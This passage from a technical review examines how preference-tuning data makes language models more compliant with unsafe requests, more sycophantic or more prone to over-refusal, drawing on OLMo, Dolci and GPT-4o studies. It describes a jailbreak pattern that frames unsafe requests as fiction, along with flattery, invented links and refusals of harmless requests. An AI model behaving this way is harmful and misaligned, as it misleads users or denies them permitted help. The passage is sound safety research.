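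Both repairs slightly raised over-refusal on XSTest, perhaps because the pairs that reward over-refusal stayed in the data. Swapping labels also slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while filtering did not noticeably change them.

### Removing the models that wrote the responses

Twenty language models wrote the responses in the OLMo 2 mixture, so Xiao and Aranguri could also test sources grouped by the model that wrote them. For each model, they calculated what percentage of its chosen responses were in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair in which either response came from one of the four models with the highest percentages, and retrained.

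They repeated this for four rankings: the probe, the judge's toxicity ratings, the judge's combined ratings of toxicity and instruction following, and a variant of the probe. The variant compares each training pair with each of the 150 behaviour differences separately, rather than with their average, and keeps the highest similarity. Removing the four models identified with this variant reduced harmful responses the most, by 84%, with no significant change on GSM8K.

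Some of the 84% may come from the amount of data deleted rather than the choice of the four models. If all 20 models contributed equally, the chance that neither response in a pair came from the four would be $\frac{16}{20}\times\frac{15}{19}=63\%$. Removing them would then delete 37% of the mixture, or about 140,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as the filtering experiment deleted. Removing four models at random would show how much of the 84% comes from the choice of models. The 84% is also the best of four attempts on the same 120 test prompts, so it is probably a slight overestimate.

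The ranking also measures how unusual a model is, not how much it influences the result. Suppose model A wrote 2% of the chosen responses and 3% of these are in the top 3,000, while model B wrote 10% and 1.5% of these are in the top 3,000. Model A ranks higher, but it supplies about 230 of the highly ranked pairs, while model B supplies about 570. The percentages also count only chosen responses, but removing a model deletes its rejected responses too. A model that refuses often could have written the rejected response in many highly ranked pairs, and this ranking would not show it.

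### How stable are the source rankings?

The four rankings each gave a different top four out of 20 models, but they may disagree less than this suggests. There are 4,845 possible sets of four, and two rankings that agree on three models but swap the fourth and fifth produce different sets.

Chance alone could cause such swaps. An average model would have about 19,000 chosen responses, and about 150 of these would be in the top 3,000. The standard error of that count is about 12, so a difference of 20 between two models is weak evidence of a real difference. An auditor should report the percentages with their standard errors and say how many models the sets have in common.

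The rankings may also disagree because the judge rates the toxicity of the text, while the probe measures how closely activations resemble one particular change in behaviour. The probe is based on an average of 150 examples. If some involve insults and others involve fraud, the average may not closely resemble either. The variant that keeps the highest similarity to any single example would then find pairs that the averaged probe misses. This could be why removing its four models was most effective, although a single comparison cannot establish that.

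A ranking also always puts some four models at the top, even if all 20 are about equally responsible. To check for this with the meta-analytic diagnostics, an auditor could treat the 20 models as studies and their percentages as effects, estimate the heterogeneity, and calculate a studentized deleted residual for each model. If no residual were large, there would be little reason to single out any four. If several models from the same developer had high percentages, the auditor should also delete them as a group, because they could mask each other. This would take almost no extra work, since it reuses the existing scores, but it would test only whether the models differ in how many suspicious pairs they supply.

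### Predicting changes before training

The probe needs a model that has already learned the behaviour. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) announced a way to look for problems before training, mostly using Dolci, the mixture for Olmo 3. The accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), gives the details.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations down into many separate features. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or religious text. The main version of the method has four steps:

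1. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 concepts.
2. Group the preference pairs by the concepts that occur in either response, ignoring which response won. This gave 512 groups, with a median of 401 pairs.
3. For each group and concept, calculate how much more often the concept's features appear in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same quantity for all pairs outside the group.

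Ignoring the labels in step 2 prevents circular reasoning. If the researchers had grouped pairs by what distinguishes the winners, they would have been certain to find groups with distinctive winners. Step 4 is necessary because chosen responses are often longer, which makes many features more common in them throughout the dataset.

For group $k$ and concept $m$, the difference and its test statistic are

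$$\Delta_{k,m}=\bar u_{\text{in}}-\bar u_{\text{out}}, \qquad z_{k,m}=\frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}.$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average advantage of the chosen responses inside or outside the group, $s^2$ is the variance of that advantage across pairs, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The statistic resembles a studentized deleted residual, but its denominator doesn't include heterogeneity variance, so even a trivial difference can produce a large $z$ in a large group.

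Partly for this reason, Bhalla and colleagues rank the combinations by the size of $\Delta$ instead. They calculate $\Delta$ separately on the odd and even rows of the dataset, keep only combinations where it has the same sign in both halves, and rank by the smaller of the two effects. The sign check is weak on its own, because about half of the roughly 417,000 combinations would pass even if none reflected a real difference. Large sources also have pairs in both halves, so an effect that comes entirely from one dataset or one response model would pass too. An auditor could instead check whether the effect persists when each source is left out in turn.

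To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and compared how it responded to Dolci prompts before and after training. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed. A second version of the method, which groups pairs by the content of the prompt, explained 58%. Many of its groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to have a visible effect. The 90% applies to concepts in responses to the same kind of prompts as in training, so the method may not predict the harmful-response rate on a safety test as accurately.

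### The pairs behind the loss of safeguards

The method found groups of Dolci pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. Many of these prompts presented the request as fiction. One prompt places the model in an invented world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer. The chosen response complies, while the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model accepted similar framings in new prompts, such as a question for a thriller about illegally converting a pistol to automatic fire.

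Bhalla and colleagues then tried several repairs on four models. Each table cell gives the average harmful-response rate, followed by the rate of compliance with harmless requests from the WildJailbreak test set. The 70-billion-parameter model used a Tulu 3 mixture, and the others used Dolci.

| Model | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
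| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Ordinary DPO made all four models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, so part of the change is a general shift towards compliance.

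For the filtering repair, the researchers estimated a refusal direction from the difference between the SFT model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They scored both responses in each pair along this direction and removed the 5% of pairs (about 13,000 in Dolci) in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one.

For Olmo 3 7B, a small total change hid large opposing effects. DPO on all of Dolci raised the harmful-response rate by only 1.2 points, from 12.0% to 13.2%. Without the 5% of pairs that were filtered out, DPO lowered the rate by 6.2 points, so by the leave-out definition those pairs added 7.4 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, filtering only brought the rate back to its level after SFT.

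This is strong evidence that a small part of the mixture has a large influence on harmful compliance. But the removed pairs do not share a common origin. The researchers selected them because they reward compliance over refusal, so the fall in the harmful-response rate is unsurprising. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fictional framing, because the filter removed other pairs that reward compliance. An auditor would still need to find out which prompt datasets and response models supplied the removed 5%.

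### What the repairs cost

Reward shaping keeps all the pairs but changes how much the model learns from them. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m_\theta+\lambda(\tilde s_c-\tilde s_r)\big),$$

where $\tilde s_c$ and $\tilde s_r$ are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is negative. Suppose $\lambda=-2$ and the chosen response scores one unit lower than the rejected one, meaning that it looks more compliant. The added term is then +2, which reduces the pair's starting weight in the gradient from $0.5\beta$ to $0.12\beta$. If the chosen response scores one unit higher, the weight rises to $0.88\beta$. The model therefore learns over seven times as much from a pair that rewards refusal as from one that rewards compliance.

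Reward shaping reduced harmful responses more than filtering did on all four models, but it usually increased over-refusal. With reward shaping, Olmo 3 7B refused about one in five harmless requests, compared with one in ten after SFT and one in fifty after ordinary DPO. Filtering was a better compromise on that model, with 5.8% harmful responses and 93.2% compliance with harmless requests. Both methods kept most or all of DPO's improvement in general accuracy.

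Bhalla and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations during training. Steering the chosen responses cut the harmful-response rate to 5.9% on Llama 3.1 8B but only to 17.9% on the 70B model. Steering the rejected responses instead lowered the 70B model's rate to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting, which explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt to keep the model from learning it as a general habit, did not consistently improve safety.

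### When filtering an obvious cluster does not help

Goodfire also tested the approach on a problem it created by inserting responses that mention goblins into about 5% of the SFT and DPO data. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and all four kinds of repair greatly reduced this. Because the researchers knew which concept to target and built a vector for it from separate examples, the experiment tests the repairs more directly than the search for unknown problems.

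Narrow behaviours that arose naturally were harder to remove. One group of Dolci pairs rewards a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen response is the story and the rejected one is a polite refusal. A rating of how strongly the model's stories showed the genre's typical features rose from 3.26 after SFT to 3.87 after DPO. Removing the whole group, 0.3% of the mixture, gave a rating of 3.91, and removing pairs by keyword gave 3.83.

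The model may have already learned the genre from the much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data, or other DPO pairs may reward fan fiction more generally. In either case, the group that most resembles the behaviour is not necessarily its main cause. Most invented web links also remained after similar pairs were removed. In response to 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the number of nonexistent links rose from 37 after SFT to 412 after DPO. Removing 9,732 pairs whose chosen response matched a pattern for links reduced the number only to 354.

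### How Olmo 3's values changed from stage to stage

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examines refusals in Olmo 3 7B less directly, by measuring which values the model favours. The test has 43,960 questions, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A judge rated how strongly each response favoured either value, and the researchers ranked all the values with a Bradley-Terry model, the one that underlies preference tuning.

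The biggest changes came from the SFT stage for the Instruct model and from DPO. Values related to safety rose during SFT, which included explicit safety datasets, and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning afterwards changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. This pattern agrees with Goodfire's results. According to a summary from MATS, the research programme that supported the work, most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. Many of the safety values rise or fall together because the responses that express them are refusals, so the results are not evidence of many separate changes.

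In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels also predicted the changes during DPO from the data alone. Like Xiao and Aranguri, they took the differences between chosen and rejected activations, then measured how well these aligned with a vector for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This prediction may also mostly reflect refusals.

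A random 1% of the data gave similar predictions, which the researchers take as a sign that the values are spread throughout it. But a concentrated signal could produce the same result. If 5% of the pairs carried the entire signal, a random sample of 2,600 pairs would still contain about 130 of them, enough for a rough estimate of the average. The filtering results suggest that the signal for harmful compliance, at least, is fairly concentrated.

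One of the method's predictions failed when the researchers tuned the SFT checkpoint on the harmlessness part of HH, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The method predicted a safer model because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. This was probably because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. An auditor should therefore compare the chosen responses with the model's own as well as with the rejected ones.

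The researchers also point out that every behaviour has a most influential pair, and there are usually other pairs that push the opposite way, so ranking pairs by influence does not explain why one side prevailed.

### Earlier results on human preference data

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from HH. They ran SFT on the chosen responses, then either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. They did not measure refusals directly, but one of their tests resembles a test of harmful compliance. In it, the user tells the model private information, asks it to keep the information secret, and then asks for it. Leaks increased by 12% on average, mostly during DPO or PPO. However, the models got better at recognising immoral actions, failing to recognise 57% of them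 before training and about 40% afterwards.

Toxicity hardly changed overall. SFT slightly increased it, presumably because the model copied the chosen responses, 5.7% of which were highly toxic. DPO and PPO then reduced it, because they compare the chosen responses with the rejected ones, which were usually more toxic (8.6% were highly toxic).

Li and colleagues also estimated how much the training examples contributed to each change, using DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. If $c_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$, their overall score for a training stage is

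$$\bar c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{\max_j |c_j|}.$$

For privacy leaks in the largest Pythia model, the score was 0.04 for SFT, 0.09 for PPO and 0.12 for DPO, which fits the observation that most of the change came after SFT. But these scores are hard to compare because they are divided by the largest contribution. If 1,000 examples each contribute 1, the score is 1. If one of them contributes 100 instead, the total contribution rises but the score falls to about 0.01. A low score can therefore mean that a few examples dominate, which is what an auditor wants to find. Adding up the unscaled contributions by source would be more useful.

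HH would suit such a comparison because it is already split into a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness part makes models agree with whatever the user says. After training, their models agreed with more than 80% of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%. Training without the helpfulness part would test that suspicion directly.

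## Can sycophancy be traced to particular sources?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several suspected causes: a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

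If that assessment is right, the primary signal had been offsetting the others, as source B cancels source A in the earlier example. Testing each change alone could easily miss this, since each may be too weak to outweigh the primary signal even if several together can. Retraining the combined update without the ratings would have measured their contribution, but OpenAI's account includes no such experiment, so the ratings are a plausible cause whose share of the effect is unknown. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so the company released the update, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

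### Changing who wrote the responses

The evidence for Olmo 3 is better, because researchers can retrain the model on parts of its preference data. Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise in sycophantic agreement during DPO to the delta-learning half of Dolci, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer after an objection such as "Are you sure?". It includes runs in which the researchers changed the labels or the models that wrote the responses.

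| Starting checkpoint | Preference data | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 SFT | none | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | all of Dolci | 31.6% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | delta-learning pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | none | 11.4% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | original Tulu 3 pairs | 7.0% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu 3 prompts, responses from the two Qwen3 models | 27.0% |
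| Tulu 3 SFT | all of Dolci | 28.6% |

The 38.1% comes from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 35%. With the higher figure, the delta-learning pairs alone exceed the full mixture by 6.5 points instead of 3, so seed noise is less likely to explain the gap.

Two comparisons in the table isolate a single factor especially well. Reversing the labels of the delta-learning pairs lowers the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%, with every prompt and response unchanged. The Tulu 3 runs use the same prompts and differ only in how the pairs were made. The original pairs lowered sycophancy, while the pairs from the two Qwen3 models more than doubled it.

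The rejected responses matter as much as the chosen ones, so an auditor who reads only the chosen ones misses half of the evidence. Six other training methods that contrast better and worse responses gave rates between 32% and 45%. Ordinary SFT on Dolci's chosen responses gave 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

The 0.6% figure needs some caution because the reversed labels also damaged the model. Its accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style test that supplied the questions, fell from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its answers named no option. The model also still switched 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option ("No, the answer is B"), so it had not become firm in general.

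### What the teachers' own rates predict

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with a short argument about what the labels reward. Suppose one of two responses came from the chosen model $C$ and the other from the rejected model $R$, and someone has to guess which is which. If $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give response $y$, the log-odds that $y_1$ came from $C$ are

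$$\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $r(y)=\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, so training on such pairs rewards whatever $C$ does more often than $R$. If that reward carries over to conversations unlike those in the data, the reward for giving in to objections is roughly $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which $C$ and $R$ give in. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%, so the reward is about 3.1.

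To test this, they generated new responses to the delta-learning prompts with nine teachers from three model families and trained separate students on various pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. The GPT-judged pairs fitted the same pattern when the researchers averaged the rates of the models that wrote the chosen responses and, separately, those of the models that wrote the rejected ones.

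The published rates of 16 students are enough to run the diagnostics from meta-analysis. A straight line through them has nearly the same fit (77%). Each doubling of the ratio adds about 4.4 points to the student's rate, and a typical prediction is off by 6 points. But six of the 16 pairs include Qwen3-0.6B, an unusually weak teacher, and only these six have log-ratios beyond ±1, which gives them very high leverage. Nearly all the slope's precision comes from them. Without them, the slope only falls from 6.4 to 6.2 points per unit of log-ratio, but its standard error grows from 0.9 to 4.7 and the line explains only 18% of the variation. The six pairs therefore agree with the others, unlike trial 4 in the BCG data, whose removal made the latitude effect disappear.

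The larger teacher is often also the more sycophantic one, so it is hard to tell whether sycophancy itself passes to the student or something else about capable models does. Two pairs in which the larger model is less sycophantic help separate these explanations, but their results conflict. For OLMo 2, choosing the larger model's responses gave a student sycophancy rate of 11.9%, against 17.9% for the smaller model's, as the log-ratio predicts. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), but choosing its responses gave a student rate of 24.5%, against 6.6% for the smaller model's. The teachers' sycophancy rates seem to matter, but they are probably not the only factor.

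Even an imperfect prediction is useful because an auditor who knows which models wrote the responses can test those models for sycophancy before tuning anything on their output.

### Why removing the top-ranked pairs failed

None of this is visible in individual pairs. Only 4% of Dolci is multi-turn. A keyword search followed by an automatic rating found 11 pairs in which the user corrects the model on a fact, and the chosen response doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them.

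Blank and colleagues also ranked the pairs with Goodfire's probe, which had worked well for harmful compliance. Removing as many as 60,000 top-ranked pairs did little to reduce sycophancy.

A second method, logit-linear selection, starts from a system prompt that describes the unwanted behaviour, in this case yielding to social pressure. It scores each pair by how much that prompt raises the model's probability of the chosen response compared with the rejected one. With Olmo's usual training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. With the settings from the method's paper, they added less than 3 points. The method worked on an older preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain these weak results.

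The amount of data mattered much more than the choice of pairs. Random selections from the delta-learning half gave these rates:

| Delta-learning pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

Since 75,000 pairs are enough to match the full mixture, Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of Dolci without reducing sycophancy. This holds only if all the remaining pairs are delta-learning pairs. Removing 70% at random would probably reduce sycophancy, because it would leave only about 37,000 delta-learning pairs, along with as many judged pairs.

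By the same numbers, the filter would have looked like a failure even if every pair it removed had come from the responsible half. Removing 60,000 delta-learning pairs would have left 65,000, enough for a rate of around 30%. The filter could have succeeded only if a small part of the data carried most of the signal.

Comparing sources can work even when ranking examples does not. Suppose every pair in a source pushes the model towards sycophancy by 0.02 units, and an attribution method measures each push with a random error of 1 unit. A single pair then gets a positive score 50.8% of the time, barely above chance. The highest-scoring pairs are those with the largest positive errors, so removing them reduces the total push no more than removing the same number at random. But the average over 125,000 pairs has a standard error of only 0.003, so that average is expected to lie about seven standard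 errors above zero. An auditor could therefore add up the probe's scores by recipe or response model, even where the ranking of single pairs is useless. This would fail if the errors were systematic, for example if the probe scored long responses higher.

Retraining avoids this problem because it measures a source's effect on the model, so nobody has to recognise the signal in the text. It worked here because the researchers divided the data by which model wrote each response, and the effect depended on that.

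The evidence that the signal is diffuse is good but indirect. If a hidden tenth of the delta-learning pairs were responsible, about a tenth of every random selection would be such pairs, so sycophancy would rise with the amount of data, just as it would with a diffuse signal. The two ranking methods might be unable to detect these pairs. A more direct test would be to divide the delta-learning pairs by topic or length and train on each part separately. If the signal is diffuse, parts of equal size should produce similar rates of sycophancy.

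### How much sycophancy is already there after SFT?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference tuning is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Across three tests, each model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

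Their tests differ from the one Blank and colleagues used:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then challenges the answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals that can include a justification or a citation. It counts changes from a correct to an incorrect answer.
- The opinion test describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model which of two positions it supports. Siding with the user counts as sycophantic.
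- The social test comes from Cheng, Yu and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* (2026). It measures whether responses to personal questions validate the user emotionally, avoid clear guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

The table compares results for the two models that both studies tested. The first two rows come from Blank and colleagues, and the last three from Yang and colleagues.

| Test | Olmo 3: SFT | Olmo 3: DPO | Tulu 3: SFT | Tulu 3: DPO |
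|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection without an alternative | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Objection naming a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 83.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The studies' results agree more closely than their main conclusions do. When users object to a factual answer without suggesting another, DPO makes Olmo 3 more sycophantic and Tulu 3 less so, and SycEval shows the same pattern. Three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found were in Olmo 3, the model tuned on Dolci.

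The results differ mainly in size, with DPO raising Olmo 3's rate by 19 points on one factual test and by 3 on the other. Part of the reason may be that when the user proposes a wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already accepts it almost every time (second row), which leaves DPO little room to raise the rate. SycEval also uses rebuttals in favor of a different answer, but a score of 60% still leaves plenty of room for an increase. Blank and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, about 7% of the MMLU test, while SycEval's questions are open-ended. Running both sets of objections on the same questions would show which difference matters.

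The 92% is also less informative than it sounds. In the opinion test, a model that ignores the user would still side with them about half the time. Counting only the excess over 50%, Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint has 83% of the DPO checkpoint's sycophancy. More importantly, the ratio describes how much sycophancy was there before DPO, whereas an auditor of preference data needs to explain the increase. If a source raised the rate from 80% to 85%, the SFT checkpoint would still have 94% of the final score despite the 5-point increase.

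Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They computed a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activates it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets, but average scores for SFT and preference data were similar. Since SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, they infer that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy overall.

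This is weak evidence about preference data. DPO responds to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which the average activation of the data does not measure. Yang and colleagues did compare the two, and chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families. The direction may also partly reflect tone, because high-scoring data often contained words such as "glad" and "pleased". Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activations raised its sycophancy by only 0.8 points out of 100 (standard error 3.4), though subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11 points. Other language models that had already been preference-tuned wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy that appears during SFT may come from earlier preference data that only those models' developers can inspect.

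Both findings can be true. Much of these models' tendency to share users' opinions and soften advice develops before preference tuning, but one recipe for preference pairs can still more than double a particular kind of sycophancy. An audit should therefore measure several kinds.

### What human annotators reward

Language models or a fixed rule ranked the responses in Dolci and Tulu 3. Many people suspect that sycophancy comes from human judgement instead, because annotators may like responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three datasets. HH contains crowdworkers' choices, Chatbot Arena votes by users of a public site that compares chatbots, and Community Alignment choices by annotators in five countries.

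A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
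| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Annotators preferred agreement, but often when the user was right. The most worrying figure is the 23.4-point preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena when the user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Averaging over all three datasets, or even over all of Chatbot Arena, would hide it.

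Community Alignment's overall gap lies nearly five standard errors below those of the other two datasets, but a residual test cannot establish that it is unusual. With only two other datasets to estimate the normal spread, the appropriate cut-off is 12.7 standard errors. The comparison also does not show why the datasets differ, because their annotators, prompts and instructions all differ.

Cheng and colleagues also applied their measures of social sycophancy to preference data. In 1,445 pairs of responses to personal questions, 38% of the preferred responses validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of the others. The preferred responses were also more often indirect (58% against 54%). In 10,000 pairs from HH, the difference was 1 percentage point for validation and 6 for indirectness. In neither set did preferred responses differ significantly from the others in how often they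 accepted the user's premise. This fits with the stage-by-stage results, in which models already accepted most doubtful premises before any post-training.

The pairs about personal questions came from three datasets, so one of them could drive the result. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, took 946 of its 1,404 queries (two thirds) from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and only 99 from UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback could therefore have shown the opposite pattern without changing the total much. Repeating the comparison without each dataset in turn would check for this, and would need no training and little work.

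Neither Bhattacharjee and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues trained a model on the human labels, so these gaps are possible causes, not measured source effects. Cheng and colleagues did show that deliberately chosen contrasts within pairs can have a large effect. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs that favoured validation only where human advisers had also given it. The original model validated users 59 points more often than humans did, and the tuned model 12 points less often. The same approach barely changed how often the model accepted doubtful premises.

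### A judge's instructions as a source

In the Tulu 3 trials, the choice among capable AI judges seemed to matter little, but the judge's instructions may matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

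They then trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning on each rubric and on an opposite rubric that played down the value. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test claims when the rubric promoted the value, 36.9% when it played the value down, and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. This difference is probably close to the worst case for such rubrics, because the researchers had selected values that were likely to produce sycophancy. Twenty randomly selected values had effects in both directions.

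Some causes of sycophancy lie outside the training data. Across 14 existing models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points. An auditor should therefore keep such profiles out of the tests or hold them constant.

### How a biased preference becomes a sycophantic model

A small preference for agreement in the data can have a larger effect on the model, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees and $p^*$ the probability after ideal training on reward $r$, with $\beta$ again controlling how close the model stays to its starting point. Their result can be written as

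$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]},$$

where both averages are over the starting model's responses. If agreeing responses all earn 1 more than correcting ones and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time then agrees 40% of the time, but one that started at 1% only reaches 2.7%. The same preference data can therefore look harmless on one SFT checkpoint and harmful on another.

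When training stays close to the starting model, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average than other responses. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy, even if agreeing responses receive lower rewards on average.

The next step is to find out which preferences create such a reward. Only pairs with one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correcting response $y_0$ can affect the difference between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the bias of a prompt as the average log-odds with which annotators choose the agreeing one:

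$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right].$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, agreement receives a higher reward on average whenever $B(x)$ is positive. The reward can favour correction even when annotators prefer agreement in most kinds of pair. For example, if they choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine kinds of pair and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are −0.28, so the reward favours correction.

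To measure how often reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several responses per prompt with a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

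They also derive the smallest correction that would prevent any increase in sycophancy, a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. They have not tried it in training. It would require detecting agreement reliably, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Dolci does not fit this account of biased labels. Blank and colleagues had a language model grade agreement in every pair, and 5.9% of chosen responses agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Based on the labels alone, DPO on Dolci should have made the model less sycophantic, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

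The amplification formula can still apply if one calculates the reward on the prompts where the behaviour appears. Dolci contains almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact, so the reward on such conversations has to come from what the model learned on other prompts. The two Qwen3 teachers differ far more in how they react to objections than in how often they endorse a false premise in the data. Comparing how often chosen and rejected responses agree with the user is a reasonable check for human preference data, but in this mixture it would have missed the half that caused most of the problem.

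## What do influence functions compute, and can they score a whole dataset?

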